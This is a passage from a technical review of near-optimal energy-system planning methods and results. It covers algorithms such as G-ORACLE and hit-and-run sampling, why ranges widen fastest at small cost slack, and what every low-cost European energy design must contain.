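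Hajikazemi and Steinke removed the nested problem with a geometric argument. Every point of the outer shape is a weighted average of its corners, and its distance to the inner shape is at most the same weighted average of the corners' distances. No point is therefore farther away than the farthest corner. Their method, G-ORACLE, lists the corners of the outer shape, computes the distance of each with a small linear program, and picks the farthest. After a cut, it discards the corners beyond the new boundary and adds new ones where the boundary crosses an edge. The rest of ORACLE, including its guarantee, stays the same.

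Adding a design to the inner shape doesn't change most of the corners' distances. Multiplying and adding a few numbers can confirm that a given corner's distance hasn't changed. In the test, this check avoided 98.7% of the recalculations for corners that remained after a cut.

That test used the European power model with 34 locations, a slack of 5% and eight properties. Because the properties have different units, Hajikazemi and Steinke scaled each one by its range. They stopped when the gap fell to 4% of the range, after 247 rounds. G-ORACLE's searches for a trial point took at most 7 seconds each and 333 seconds in total. They also ran ORACLE's version of the search on the same shapes, and it took about 12% longer with each round. They stopped running it at round 94, when the search took over 8 hours and the gap was still 7.7%. G-ORACLE had spent 23 seconds on all its searches up to that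 round.

The energy model itself is still slow to solve. Each round needs two solves, with median times of 232 and 159 seconds, so 247 rounds take about 27 hours. The 4% tolerance is also large in absolute terms. Fixed-mount solar capacity ranges from about 184 to 1,290 GW in this space, so 4% of the range is 44 GW.

The guarantee also depends on accurate arithmetic. Rounding errors had made one program for listing the corners drop 88% of them by the last round. It understated the gap in 66 rounds, by up to a third of a percentage point, which could end a search too early. An exact version was correct but took 41.5 hours in total. The program that Hajikazemi and Steinke recommend also rounds its numbers, but its gap matched the exact one almost perfectly in every round. They have tested only eight properties, and the number of corners could become a problem with more.

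### Making each solve cheaper

Another way to speed up the search is to reuse work from one solve to the next. *Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the solver itself. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region until no neighboring corner is better. Funplex saves every corner it visits, many of which are near-optimal designs, whereas a normal search keeps only the last. It also checks whether each corner is the best one for any other direction on its list. After finishing one direction, it moves to the remaining direction at the smallest angle to it, because that direction's best corner is probably nearby.

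Funke and colleagues report that Funplex was five times faster than existing methods and mapped the space better. Their test model, a small energy hub that supplies heat and power to a machine that captures carbon dioxide from the air, had only 450 unknowns. They ran all the methods on their own simplex code, which takes 7 seconds to solve a problem that the commercial solver Gurobi can solve in 0.2 seconds. The result therefore shows that the idea saves steps, but not that it outperforms the software modelers use. They warn that the present version may run out of memory or become unstable on large models.

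For large models, Lau and colleagues split the problem into investment and operation. One program selects a set of plants and lines. Separate programs, run in parallel, then find the cheapest way to operate that set in each of the 52 weeks of the year. Each weekly program also produces a cut, a straight-line lower bound on that week's operating cost as a function of the investments. The first program uses these cuts to select a better set, and the process repeats until the set fits the budget to within 0.5%.

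The cuts describe the cost of operating a given set of plants, which doesn't depend on the search direction, so cuts from one search remain valid in all the others. Without shared cuts, the early proposals in a 26-zone model cost about ten times the budget. But sharing too many slows the first program, which has to handle all of them. Lau and colleagues therefore group similar directions, because a cut is most accurate near the design that produced it. They report that the method was faster than solving the whole model at once for most of the sizes they tested, and used less memory.

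### Extreme designs and typical designs

When a solver maximizes a weighted sum over a flat-sided shape, it can always find the best value at a corner. So the designs from ranges, random directions and SPORES lie on the edge of the near-optimal space, where some trade-off has gone as far as the budget or another constraint allows. These designs are useful for finding limits, but they don't show what cheap systems usually look like.

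The two-source country shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a computer draws search directions evenly from all around a circle. The share of directions that lead to a corner depends on how sharp it is:

| Corner | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Share of random searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All wind with some waste | 102 | 0 | 38% |
| Least cost | 100 | 0 | 12% |

Half the searches return the even split because it is a very sharp corner, yet plans with more than 45 TWh of solar make up only 1% of the triangle, and the average amount of solar across the triangle is 17 TWh. No search returns the plan with 75 TWh of wind and 25 TWh of solar. Lau and colleagues say that in real studies, too, how often a value appears among the alternatives has no relation to how feasible or likely it is.

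Averaging several corners with random weights gives designs in the interior, but these tend to bunch in the middle, so they are not typical either. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this by cutting the hull into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and drawing points evenly within them. Lau and colleagues note that this method becomes impractical beyond about ten dimensions.

Hit-and-run sampling, a random-walk method from the 1980s, does not need to cut up the shape. Turan and colleagues suggest it for drawing designs evenly once a map of the space exists. It repeats four steps:

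1. Start at any point inside the space.
2. Choose a random direction and draw a line through the point in that direction.
3. Find where the line leaves the space at each end.
4. Jump to a random place on the line between those ends, with every place equally likely, and return to step 2.

Suppose the walk in the two-source country is at 80 TWh of wind and 21 of solar, and the direction swaps one for the other. The total along this line is always 101 TWh, so the cost cap allows at most 25 TWh of solar. The walk then jumps to a random amount of solar between 0 and 25 TWh, with every amount equally likely. If it lands on 9 TWh of solar, it has 92 of wind. After enough jumps, the chance of finding the walk in any part of the triangle is proportional to that part's area. Successive points are similar, so researchers usually keep only one point per fixed number of jumps. Long, thin shapes need more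 jumps unless the researcher first rescales them to be rounder.

Drawing points this way with the full energy model would take two solves per jump to find the ends of the line. With a finished map, it takes very little computation. In the European test of G-ORACLE, the final outer shape has 509 flat boundaries, so finding the ends takes 509 simple calculations. Points drawn from the outer shape may lie outside the true space by up to the tolerance, while points from the inner shape are always near-optimal. Each point is a list of totals, so a planner who wants to know where the plants would go must fix those totals and solve the full model once more.

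Which designs count as typical also depends on how the modeler lists their properties. Changing the units from gigawatts to megawatts makes no difference, but splitting a property in two does. Suppose the modeler of the two-source country lists rooftop solar and solar farms separately, both at €52 per MWh. There are now many ways to build 25 TWh of solar and only one way to build none, so an even sample contains more solar. The average amount of solar rises from 17 to 25 TWh, although prices and the budget are the same.

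## How different are designs within a few percent of least cost?

Designs that cost 2% more than the cheapest one can contain far more or far less wind or solar power. Lombardi and colleagues collected results from six recent studies of single European countries, the western United States and the whole of Europe, some covering electricity alone and others all energy use. When costs were allowed to rise by 2%, wind capacity differed from the least-cost design by up to 47% and solar capacity by up to 68%.

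These percentages are relative to all the renewable capacity in the least-cost design, not to wind or solar alone. Suppose that design has 600 GW of wind and 400 GW of solar, for a total of 1,000 GW. A 47% change in wind is 470 GW, which would either reduce wind to 130 GW or raise it to 1,070 GW. A 68% change in solar is 680 GW, which can only be an increase, because there are only 400 GW to remove. Dividing by total renewable capacity adjusts for the size of the system, and it also works for technologies that the least-cost design leaves out. In the two-source country of the worked example, a 2% slack lets solar grow from zero to 50 TWh. That increase can't be expressed as a percentage of solar's initial output, but it is half of the country's total output.

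Both figures are the largest in a selected set of studies, possibly from different studies, so they show how far apart cheap designs can be, not how far apart they usually are. The measure also compares capacity in gigawatts, not electricity generated, and a gigawatt of solar panels usually produces less in a year than a gigawatt of wind turbines. In the Moroccan weather data used in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters, 2025), wind turbines average 44% of their full output and solar panels 29%, so replacing 1 GW of wind takes about 1.5 GW of solar. Neumann and Brown attribute most of the variety in total capacity among their designs to this difference. It probably also explains part of the gap between 47% and 68%.

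### Half a percent in a European power system

Neumann and Brown also looked at slacks well below 2%. They used their European model, with 100 regions and two-hour steps, to find the lowest and highest possible values of eight totals: all wind, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, gas turbines, hydrogen storage, batteries and transmission. They repeated this for eight slacks from 0.5% to 10% and for emissions cuts of 80%, 95% and 100% from 1990 levels. This gave 384 designs, which took an average of 6.5 hours each to compute. The model keeps today's grid and hydropower and builds everything else from scratch, so much of the system can vary between designs.

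The least-cost system with no emissions costs €246 billion a year, or about €78 for each MWh of demand. Offshore wind supplies a little over half of the electricity, onshore wind 24% and solar 16%, and the grid is 71% larger than today's. A slack of 0.5% adds €1.2 billion a year, or about 40 cents per MWh. Within that slack, onshore wind capacity can rise or fall by about 200 GW and offshore wind by about 150 GW, compared with roughly 750 GW of total wind capacity in the least-cost system.

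Adding 200 GW of onshore wind can raise total costs by only €1.2 billion a year because savings elsewhere offset most of the cost of the turbines, which is almost €24 billion a year at the study's prices. Total wind capacity can rise by only about 100 GW at this slack, so a design with 200 GW more onshore wind must have at least 100 GW less offshore wind. Offshore turbines cost between €165 and €178 per kilowatt a year, so this reduction saves about €17 billion a year. Changes elsewhere in the system have to cover most of the remainder. The net cost is small because onshore and offshore wind do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost.

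The climate target affects the ranges too. In a global model, Price and Keppo had found that tighter emission caps left less freedom in choosing power plants. Neumann and Brown found that stricter targets raise the minimum amounts of some technologies but also widen the ranges, because the system has more capacity in total. Part of the widening may come from defining slack as a percentage of the least cost, which rises as the target tightens. With an 80% cut in emissions, the least-cost system costs €165 billion a year, so a 0.5% slack is €0.8 billion, a third less than with a 100% cut.

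### Why the first percent buys the most

The ranges open fastest near the optimum, and for linear models this follows from a short proof. Write M(ε) for the largest wind capacity that any design can have at slack ε. Take the design with the most wind at 0% slack and the one with the most wind at 2%, and average them entry by entry. As with any such average, the result meets every constraint, and it costs at most 1% more than the minimum. Its wind capacity is halfway between the two maxima. The design with the most wind at 1% slack must have at least that much:

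M(1%) ≥ ½ M(0%) + ½ M(2%)

Subtracting M(0%) from both sides gives

M(1%) − M(0%) ≥ ½ [M(2%) − M(0%)]

So a 1% slack allows at least half of the increase that a 2% slack allows. Mixing the designs in other proportions gives the general rule. For any share t between 0 and 1,

M(tε) − M(0) ≥ t [M(ε) − M(0)]

The same averaging works between any two slacks, so M is concave, meaning its graph never bends upward. The minimum is convex for the same reason, so the width of the range is concave too. A 1% slack therefore gives at least half the width of a 2% slack and at least a tenth of the width of a 10% slack.

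This happens because the solver makes the cheapest swaps first. In the two-source country, each of the first four percentage points of slack lets 25 TWh of solar replace wind, so at 4% the country is all solar. A fifth point adds only about 1 TWh of solar, all of it wasted, because there is no wind left to replace. Similarly, in the European model, solar capacity can fall by a third with 1% slack, but removing the other two-thirds takes another 9 percentage points.

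The proof limits how much a larger budget can widen a range. Doubling the slack can at most double the width, so a planner who finds a range only 5 GW wide at 1% will find one at most 10 GW wide at 2%. The proof doesn't show that ranges are wide, because it also holds for a model with hardly any freedom. It holds too for a model whose ranges grow linearly, with the second percent of slack adding as much width as the first.

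The result applies to totals that are weighted sums of the unknowns, such as the wind capacity of a country. It can fail when plants come only in whole units, as can the claim that ranges have no gaps. For example, if the budget is just short of the price of a reactor, a small increase makes it possible to build a whole one.

### Europe's whole energy system

Electricity is only part of energy use. Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, modeled all of it, including heating, road transport, aviation, shipping and industry, in 98 regions and two-hour steps. Their Europe is carbon-neutral and imports no energy. They used SPORES, the method that looks for differences in location, to find 441 designs within 10% of the least cost, and then compared them on nine measures. Six of these were:

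| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Power that all storage can deliver at once | 0.03 TW | 11 TW |
| Share of the available leftover biomass fuels in use | 0% | 100% |
| Share of heat demand met with electricity | 4% | 100% |
| Share of road transport in electric vehicles | 53% | 100% |
| Average electricity imports per country, per year | 4 TWh | 69 TWh |
| Share of available wind and solar output left unused | 0% | 6% |

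A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW, so the largest storage fleet is more than 300 times as powerful as the smallest. A slack of 10% is more than a few percent, but because the width of each range is concave in the slack, we can calculate a minimum width for smaller budgets. The amount of biomass available is fixed, so biofuel use is a weighted sum, and at least a fifth of its range, or 20 percentage points, must remain at a 2% slack. For storage, a fifth of the range is about 2.2 TW. The ranges at 2% could be much wider, and the 441 designs may not include the true extremes at 10%.

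The designs also differ in where they produce fuel and electricity. Several make most of Europe's synthetic fuel in Britain and Ireland, where the wind is strong. In another, which uses little storage, eastern European countries make much of the fuel, import electricity for it and rely on many new power lines. Yet another uses much more solar power in southern Europe, splits fuel production between the north and the south, and needs few new lines.

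Pickering and colleagues cite two earlier studies of a carbon-neutral Europe that disagree on the electricity mix. One gets 32% of its electricity from wind and 62% from solar, and the other gets 63% from wind and 20% from solar. Both mixes are possible within the set of designs that Pickering and colleagues produced. Two teams can therefore publish very different least-cost systems without either making a mistake, if slightly different assumptions move the optimum across a region where cost barely changes.

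The same percentage of slack is a larger sum in a model that covers more costs, so it allows larger changes to the design. If the two-source country also spends €5 billion a year on things that no plan can avoid, and the modeler adds this to the system cost, the least cost rises to €10 billion and 2% of it rises from €100 million to €200 million. The country can now switch all of its wind to solar, although neither source has changed in price. So a slack of 2% in a model of all energy use can't be compared directly with 2% in a model of electricity. Pickering and colleagues also point out that the total cost is hard to interpret in a model of all energy use, because no single person or company pays it. Households buy the cars and the heating, utilities buy the power lines, and a change of 2% overall may be a large change for one of them.

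### Hydrogen and captured carbon

*Diverse Decarbonization Pathways Under Near Cost-Optimal Futures* (Sinha, Eshraghi and colleagues, 2024) explores near-optimal futures for the United States. As Kchaou and colleagues summarize the results, some of these futures make hydrogen with electricity, while others make it from fossil fuels and capture the carbon. The sectors that use the hydrogen also vary widely. Making hydrogen with electricity requires an industry built on electrolyzers (machines that split water) and cheap power, while making it from fossil fuels requires one built on gas supply and places to store carbon dioxide.

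Sinha's explainer *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization* (2024) compares the cheapest net-zero pathway for the United States with two near-optimal ones. One alternative has lower emissions from electricity and removes more carbon dioxide directly from the air. The other uses more electricity and more carbon capture and storage. Each alternative represents a group of similar designs that a clustering algorithm found in a larger collection. Sinha warns that such groups can mislead if the search that produced the collection was not thorough.

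Carbon management in Europe offers numbers at two small slacks. Kalweit, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal solutions for carbon capture, conversion, storage, and removal strategies*, modeled a net-zero European energy system with 39 regions and 750 time steps. Its least-cost design captures 412 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 350 million at power plants, factories and fuel plants and 62 million directly from the air. Of this, 200 million tonnes go underground, 127 million become methanol and 85 million become synthetic oil. The table compares three of these amounts with the furthest that a near-optimal design can move them:

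| Million tonnes of CO₂ a year | Least cost | 1% slack | 5% slack | Part of the change reached at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most captured from the air | 62 | 213 | 292 | 66% |
| Least captured at plants and factories | 350 | 188 | 126 | 72% |
| Most turned into synthetic oil | 85 | 122 | 219 | 28% |

The last column must be at least 20% because of concavity, since 1% is a fifth of 5%. The first two rows are far above 20%, so the first swaps are cheap and the later ones expensive. Synthetic oil is only a little above 20% because its extra cost per tonne rises slowly as more oil is made from captured carbon, which takes a lot of hydrogen and therefore more wind and solar power.

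Among plans that cost up to 5% more than the cheapest, synthetic oil can supply anywhere from 9% to 76% of Europe's oil demand. Europe could therefore keep burning mostly fossil oil in its planes and remove the carbon elsewhere, or it could replace most of the fossil oil. Kalweit and colleagues conclude that neither strategy has a clear cost advantage. They add that this freedom is no reason to delay cutting emissions, because the physical limits of carbon removal are uncertain.

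Those limits also set the width of the ranges. The researchers capped underground storage at 200 million tonnes a year, and the cheapest design already stores that much, so a larger budget cannot increase storage. In an earlier European study, Millinger and colleagues assumed a cap of 600 million tonnes and more than four times as much biomass. Their designs within 5% of least cost capture up to 1,000 million tonnes a year from bioenergy, compared with less than 400 million in the 2026 study.

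The number of substitutes in a model also matters. The newer model includes forests, crushed rock spread on fields to absorb carbon dioxide, and deep-rooted crops. With these, carbon capture from bioenergy can fall to 38 million tonnes at a 5% slack, compared with more than 250 million when capture from the air is the only replacement. Some of that difference may come from the other assumptions, but it matches the effect of close substitutes in the worked example.

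### Where the space is narrow

Belgium wants to import 20 TWh of hydrogen a year, and Kchaou and colleagues modeled the supply from Morocco. Solar panels and wind turbines there would power electrolyzers. The hydrogen could travel as it is, or as ammonia, methane or methanol that plants in Belgium would turn back into hydrogen. Each of the four could go by ship or by pipeline. The team mapped the designs within 10% of the least cost separately for each of the eight pathways.

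Within a pathway, the equipment can vary widely. To ship pure hydrogen, Morocco could build between 0 and about 10 GW of wind power, and between 0 and about 20 GW of solar power. The least-cost designs for hydrogen, ammonia and methane have almost no batteries, but near-optimal designs can have up to 60 GWh. In a sample of designs from each space, the least-cost design was not among the most common combinations of equipment.

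The choice of pathway is much more limited. Hydrogen by pipeline costs €91 per MWh, so a 10% slack allows costs up to about €100. The cheapest pathway that carries the hydrogen as another fuel, ammonia by ship, costs €180. Making ammonia and converting it back to hydrogen requires extra plants and wastes energy. Each MWh of hydrogen delivered this way takes 2.97 MWh of electricity, compared with 1.64 by pipeline. No mix of wind and solar can make up for that. If Belgium used the ammonia directly, the cost gap would nearly disappear.

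Other kinds of infrastructure can also have very different plans at similar cost. In the 1981 sewer study, plans costing up to 10% more than the cheapest differed widely in both plants and sewers. But the study used a small model of a single region, so it doesn't show how common this is outside energy.

### Extremes that exclude each other

The worked example showed that a plan cannot always combine the lowest values of two ranges, and the same is true in the large models. In Neumann and Brown's model of the European power system, a 0.5% slack allows onshore wind to fall by about 200 GW or offshore wind by about 150 GW. Total wind capacity can fall by only about 100 GW, not the combined 350 GW, because cutting one kind of wind power relies on building more of the other. The ranges for onshore and offshore wind alone would not have shown this, but Neumann and Brown also searched for the limits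 of total wind capacity.

Carbon capture has a similar floor. No design in Kalweit and colleagues' results captures less than 384 million tonnes a year in total, though each type of capture can fall much lower. At a 5% slack, capture at plants and factories can fall to 126 million tonnes. Capture from the air can fall to 62 million or lower, since 62 million is its level in the least-cost design. These two amounts add up to only 188 million tonnes, but they can't occur in the same design. The model requires fixed amounts of oil and methanol for aviation, shipping and industry, so a system that captures less carbon in one way has to capture more in the other.

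Kchaou and colleagues warn against "cherry picking" for this reason. If Morocco builds little wind power for the hydrogen pathway, solar capacity has to be in the upper part of its range, from about 9 to 20 GW, and the system needs more electrolyzers and usually more hydrogen storage. The team sorted its designs with a decision tree, which splits them by one capacity after another, to show what each choice requires of the rest of the system.

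Correlations can give a rougher picture of these links. In the European power model, designs with more hydrogen storage tend to have more wind power, and those with more batteries tend to have more solar. But the correlations depend on which searches produced the designs. Neumann and Brown note that two kinds of offshore wind farm appear closely linked in their data only because every search treated them as a group.

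Pickering and colleagues compared 441 designs on nine measures, each defined so that a low value is broadly desirable and scaled by its highest value. No design had more than four measures within 15 percentage points of their lowest values, though a design outside the 441 might have five. Keeping some measures low leaves less choice than keeping others low. Designs with little storage can still differ widely in biofuel use, new power lines and electric heating. Designs with little biofuel nearly all heat buildings with electricity and charge cars when power is plentiful, and limiting electricity imports between countries leaves even less choice.

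*Enabling agency* (2023) notes that when one country or region uses its freedom to choose, the options for the rest of Europe change. A range for wind power in Germany assumes that other countries will adapt to whatever Germany builds. The range for France assumes that Germany will adapt to France, so the two governments cannot both count on their full ranges.

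## What must every low-cost design contain, and what can it leave out?

Low-cost designs that differ widely can still share features, such as a minimum amount of wind power. Planners can commit to the shared features early, while debate about the rest continues. Neumann and Brown call an investment that appears in every near-optimal design a must-have, and one that appears in none a must-avoid. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) use both terms in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, and call an investment that appears in some designs but not others a real choice.

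### Testing for a must-have

To find out whether every near-optimal design needs wind, the solver minimizes total wind capacity under the cost cap. If the minimum is above zero, every near-optimal design has at least that much wind. Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, call this requirement a necessary condition. They prove that only the minimum is worth reporting for a given total. A lower floor is also valid but adds no information, and a higher one is violated by the design the solver found.

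In the two-source country with 2% slack, every plan includes at least 50 TWh of wind, so wind is a must-have. Solar is optional because its minimum is zero.

A list of low-cost designs is a less reliable way to identify must-haves. One design without batteries proves that batteries aren't required, but a thousand designs with wind power don't prove that wind is, because the search may have missed a design without it. In the Swiss test by Turan and colleagues, common methods missed some near-optimal designs. Minimizing the component directly avoids this problem but takes one more solve for each question.

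The minimum falls as the slack grows. The slack at which it reaches zero is the component's elimination threshold, which equals the percentage by which the least cost rises when the component is forbidden. Without wind, the two-source country pays €5.2 billion instead of €5 billion, so the threshold for wind is 4%. If no design works without a component, no amount of slack will remove it.

### What the least-cost design leaves out

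The least-cost design for the two-source country has no solar, but designs within 2% of its cost include up to 50 TWh of it. So a component can be absent from the optimum without being a must-avoid. The test is to maximize the component under the cost cap and see whether the maximum is zero.

In large models, too, near-optimal designs can include technologies that the optimum leaves out. The optimum in Kalweit and colleagues' net-zero European system includes no biochar (charcoal that stores carbon in soil) and no synthetic methane. With 1% slack, biochar can reach 80% of its potential, and synthetic methane can also appear. Kchaou and colleagues found batteries in near-optimal designs for Moroccan hydrogen, but not in most of the least-cost ones.

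In a linear model, strict must-avoids hardly exist once there is any slack. Take a workable design that contains the component, however expensive, and blend a small share t of it into the least-cost design. The blend meets every constraint. If the expensive design costs C, the blend stays under the cap as long as

t ≤ εC* / (C − C*)

This share is above zero for any positive slack, so some near-optimal design contains a little of the component. The exceptions are plants that come only in whole units and components that the constraints rule out in every design. Suppose the two-source country could also buy power at €200 per MWh, four times the price of wind. With 2% slack, it could buy 0.67 TWh. A useful must-avoid therefore needs a limit, such as "no more than 1 TWh".

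Maximizing capacity can also mislead, because the solver may add plants that never run. Bergup and colleagues found unused capacity in some of their designs with more than 5% slack and left those designs out of one comparison. Maximizing the energy a plant delivers instead of its capacity reduces this problem.

### Elimination thresholds in a fully renewable Europe

Neumann and Brown minimized each technology in their European power system at eight levels of slack. With no emissions allowed, they found that the system could do without any one of the three main sources of electricity:

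| Technology removed | Share of electricity in the least-cost design | Slack at which it can go | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 24% | 4% | €10 billion |
| Offshore wind | 55% | 7.5% | €18 billion |
| Solar | 16% | 10% | €25 billion |

The true thresholds may be somewhat lower, because the study tested only certain levels, such as 3% and 4% but nothing in between. Solar has the smallest share of the three but is the most expensive to remove. This is probably because the two kinds of wind power can replace each other, while no other source in the model produces most of its electricity in summer.

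The system can't drop both kinds of wind at once. Even at 10% slack, it needs more than 500 GW of wind, about two-thirds of the roughly 750 GW in the least-cost design. Doubling the slack can at most double this reduction, so at least 250 GW must remain at 20% slack, which is beyond the levels tested.

Batteries are never essential in this model. Some hydrogen storage is essential, but only because the zero-emissions target rules out gas plants, which would otherwise cover long periods with little wind. Designs with as little hydrogen storage as possible need extra wind and solar capacity and waste far more of its output.

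The need for new power lines also depends on the emissions target. With an 80% cut, Europe can avoid all grid expansion by spending 2% more than the lowest-cost plan. With a 100% cut, some expansion remains necessary even at 10% above the lowest cost, although the total grid can range from slightly larger than today's to almost double its size.

Neumann and Brown also call a link between northern and southern Germany a "no-regret" investment up to 15 GW, based on the design with the least grid expansion. But the solver minimized expansion of the whole grid, not of this link, so another low-cost design might omit it.

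A single country has even more choice. With a 95% cut in emissions, any one country can give up any one generation or storage technology and the European system stays within 5% of its least cost, though the country's neighbors have to make up the difference. That 5% is about €10 billion a year for the whole continent, which would be a very large sum for a small country to cause others to spend. The result doesn't cover every country doing this at once.

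### Substitutes, complements and conditions on sums

A low-cost design can leave out either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. This suggests a general test for any two substitutes, which is to compare the minimum of their total across low-cost designs with the sum of their separate minimums.

min(A + B) − (min A + min B)

The gap between the minimum total and the sum of the separate minimums is never negative, and a large gap means that each component can shrink only because the other can grow. At 10% slack, onshore and offshore wind can each fall to zero separately, but their minimum total is over 500 GW.

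Dubois and Ernst applied the idea to a model of European electricity in 2050, with one location per country and a 99% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 levels. They measured grid capacity in terawatt-kilometers (TWkm), where one TWkm is a gigawatt of line capacity over 1,000 kilometers.

| Total | Least-cost design | Floor for near-optimal designs |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, offshore wind and solar | 862 GW | 600 GW, even at 20% slack |
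| Onshore wind | 168 GW | Falls to zero |
| Solar | 367 GW | Falls to zero |
| Offshore wind | 327 GW | About 200 GW at 10% slack |
| Batteries | 249 GW | Zero at 5% slack |
| New lines between countries | 146 TWkm | Half at 10% slack, then levels off near 60 TWkm |

The 600 GW floor applies to combined capacity, which is smallest when the system uses turbines that run for many hours a year. A system that relied mainly on solar would need much more capacity. The 200 GW figure for offshore wind comes from a summary of these results in *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (Dubois, Dumas and colleagues, 2023).

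The floor for grid expansion depends strongly on how many lines are counted together. None of the four lines that expand the most in the least-cost design needs any expansion once the slack passes 2.5%. For all the lines that connect Great Britain or Norway to the rest of Europe, the floor reaches zero before 5%. At 20% slack, France still needs 5 TWkm of new lines and Germany needs 8, compared with 58 and 34 in the least-cost design. So Europe needs a bigger grid, but the results don't show that it needs any particular line between countries.

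A broader total has a floor at least as high as any of its parts, but it is less informative. In the two-source country, wind and solar combined have a floor of 100 TWh at any slack, which is just the demand. The most useful conditions cover a group narrow enough to guide a decision but broad enough that no low-cost design can omit all its members.

Complements are components that grow together. In Neumann and Brown's designs, the grid and hydrogen storage both grow with wind power, so they become complements in systems with a lot of renewable power, even though each can partly replace the other. Kchaou and colleagues found the opposite relationship between wind power and methanol, one of the fuels that could carry hydrogen to Belgium by ship. Designs with a lot of wind power leave methanol out because methanol plants need a steady supply of hydrogen. Committing to large wind farms in Morocco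 would in effect make methanol a must-avoid.

### Other places and other sectors

The same test gives very different kinds of must-haves in other systems. Dubois and colleagues studied all energy use in Belgium in 2035 under a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. They sought to minimize both cost and the energy needed to build and run the system. A design counts as near-optimal if both measures are within a set percentage of their values in at least one of the best trade-offs.

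The least-cost design gets 185 TWh of energy from Belgian sources and imports 202 TWh. With 10% slack on both measures, Belgian sources can shrink to 60 TWh, but imports can't fall below 174 TWh. More slack doesn't lower that floor, because the model limits how much wind, sun and biomass the country can use, including a 10 GW cap on onshore wind. None of the fuels that the researchers tested separately is essential. Renewable methanol, natural gas and imported electricity can each fall to zero or nearly zero with 5% slack.

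Dubois and colleagues conclude that no single resource is essential. They tested three resources, chosen because their use hardly varied among the best trade-offs between cost and energy. They didn't test renewable hydrogen, which also appears in both the least-cost and the least-energy design. They searched only around a sample of the best trade-offs, so the true minimum for imports could be lower than 174 TWh. If cost were the only objective, the minimum would be exact.

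Kalweit and colleagues found that a net-zero Europe must store carbon dioxide underground. The minimum is 163 million tonnes a year at 1% slack and 96 million at 5%, compared with 200 million in the least-cost design. Europe must also capture carbon at power plants and factories, but within 1% slack it can swap one fossil-fueled source of captured carbon for another, or one biomass plant for another. It can leave out deep-rooted crops at 1% slack. Forests are still required at 5% slack, but their contribution can fall to 1 million tonnes from a full potential of 83 million.

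| System | Slack | What every design needs | What can go, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| European electricity, no emissions (Neumann and Brown) | 10% | Wind, some hydrogen storage, some new grid | Onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, batteries |
| European electricity, 99% cut (Dubois and Ernst) | 20% | Offshore wind, some new grid | Onshore wind, solar, batteries |
| All Belgian energy (Dubois and colleagues) | 10% | Imported energy | Methanol, gas or electricity imports |
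| European carbon management (Kalweit and colleagues) | 5% | Underground storage, capture at plants and factories | Deep-rooted crops, biochar, synthetic methane |
| Moroccan hydrogen by ship, without conversion to another fuel (Kchaou and colleagues) | 10% | Electrolyzers | Wind, solar, batteries, hydrogen storage |

Every low-cost design includes some technologies simply because the model offers no alternative, and planners could identify these without an optimization model. Electrolyzers are the only way to make hydrogen in the Moroccan model, although their capacity can fall to about 60% of the optimum. *Technology configurations for decarbonizing residential heat supply through district heating* (2026) reports 515 designs within 10% of least cost, and the only technology they all need is the pipelines that carry the heat. On the German university campus that Bergup and colleagues studied,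 the public grid supplies at least 90% of the electricity in all 691 designs, including some allowed to cost up to 30% more than the optimum, because the model's only other sources are a small amount of solar and a possible biowaste plant.

Near-optimal designs tend to need a large total from a group of options that can replace one another, but not much from any single option. This is true of wind in Europe, imports in Belgium and carbon capture across Europe. Batteries are dispensable in the models of both European electricity and Moroccan hydrogen. The Moroccan designs are flexible in other ways too, except that if methanol carries the hydrogen, every near-optimal design needs at least 12 GW of solar and 16 GWh of hydrogen storage.

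### When a must-have stops being one

Offshore wind can be left out at 7.5% slack in Neumann and Brown's model of European electricity, but not even at 20% in Dubois and Ernst's. The most likely reason is a limit on land. Dubois and Ernst allow at most 447 GW of onshore wind in all of Europe, while Neumann and Brown's system needs more than 500 GW of wind in total, all of which would have to be on land in a design without offshore wind. The models also differ in other ways, such as the 94 GW of nuclear power that Dubois and Ernst include, so the land limit may not be the whole explanation.

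The two models also differ on hydrogen storage, which is essential in one but missing from Dubois and Ernst's list of technologies. This is partly because Dubois and Ernst chose a 99% emissions cut instead of 100%, so that the problem would have a solution. Their system works without hydrogen storage, with gas plants that can use the last 1% of emissions.

Whether a low-cost design needs a technology depends as much on the available substitutes as on the target. Kalweit and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Millinger and colleagues that fully replacing carbon capture from bioenergy with capture from the air would raise costs by 14%. Kalweit and colleagues' own model includes more options for carbon removal, and a 5% slack makes much of the bioenergy capture unnecessary. Other minimum requirements come from fixed inputs. The researchers assigned at least 72% of the biomass in their model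 to industrial heat, which makes capture at factories more attractive in every design.

Small changes in price can have the same effect. In the two-source country with 2% slack, the 50 TWh floor for wind can disappear without any change to wind itself. It disappears if solar costs €49 per MWh instead of €52. It also disappears if a third source is available at €51, because replacing all the wind would then cost exactly the €100 million that the slack allows.

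Dubois and Ernst acknowledge that their conditions hold for only one set of inputs. They suggest looking for "meta-necessary" conditions that hold across several sets, but leave the method for finding and guaranteeing them to later work.

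## What can a small extra cost buy in land, fairness or environmental impact?

A planner who accepts more than the minimum cost usually wants something in return, such as less land under turbines, a fairer spread of power plants, or less pollution from mines and factories. To measure what the extra money can buy, researchers set a budget above the minimum cost and look for the design within it that does best on a second objective.

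### The price of saving land

The land an energy system occupies is a weighted sum of its capacities, with each technology weighted by the area it needs per gigawatt. The averaging proof for minimizing wind power under the cost cap therefore also applies to minimizing land. A 1% slack saves at least a tenth as much land as a 10% slack, and no later percentage point of slack can save more than the first. The same holds for any other second objective that is a weighted sum, such as imports or the length of new power lines.

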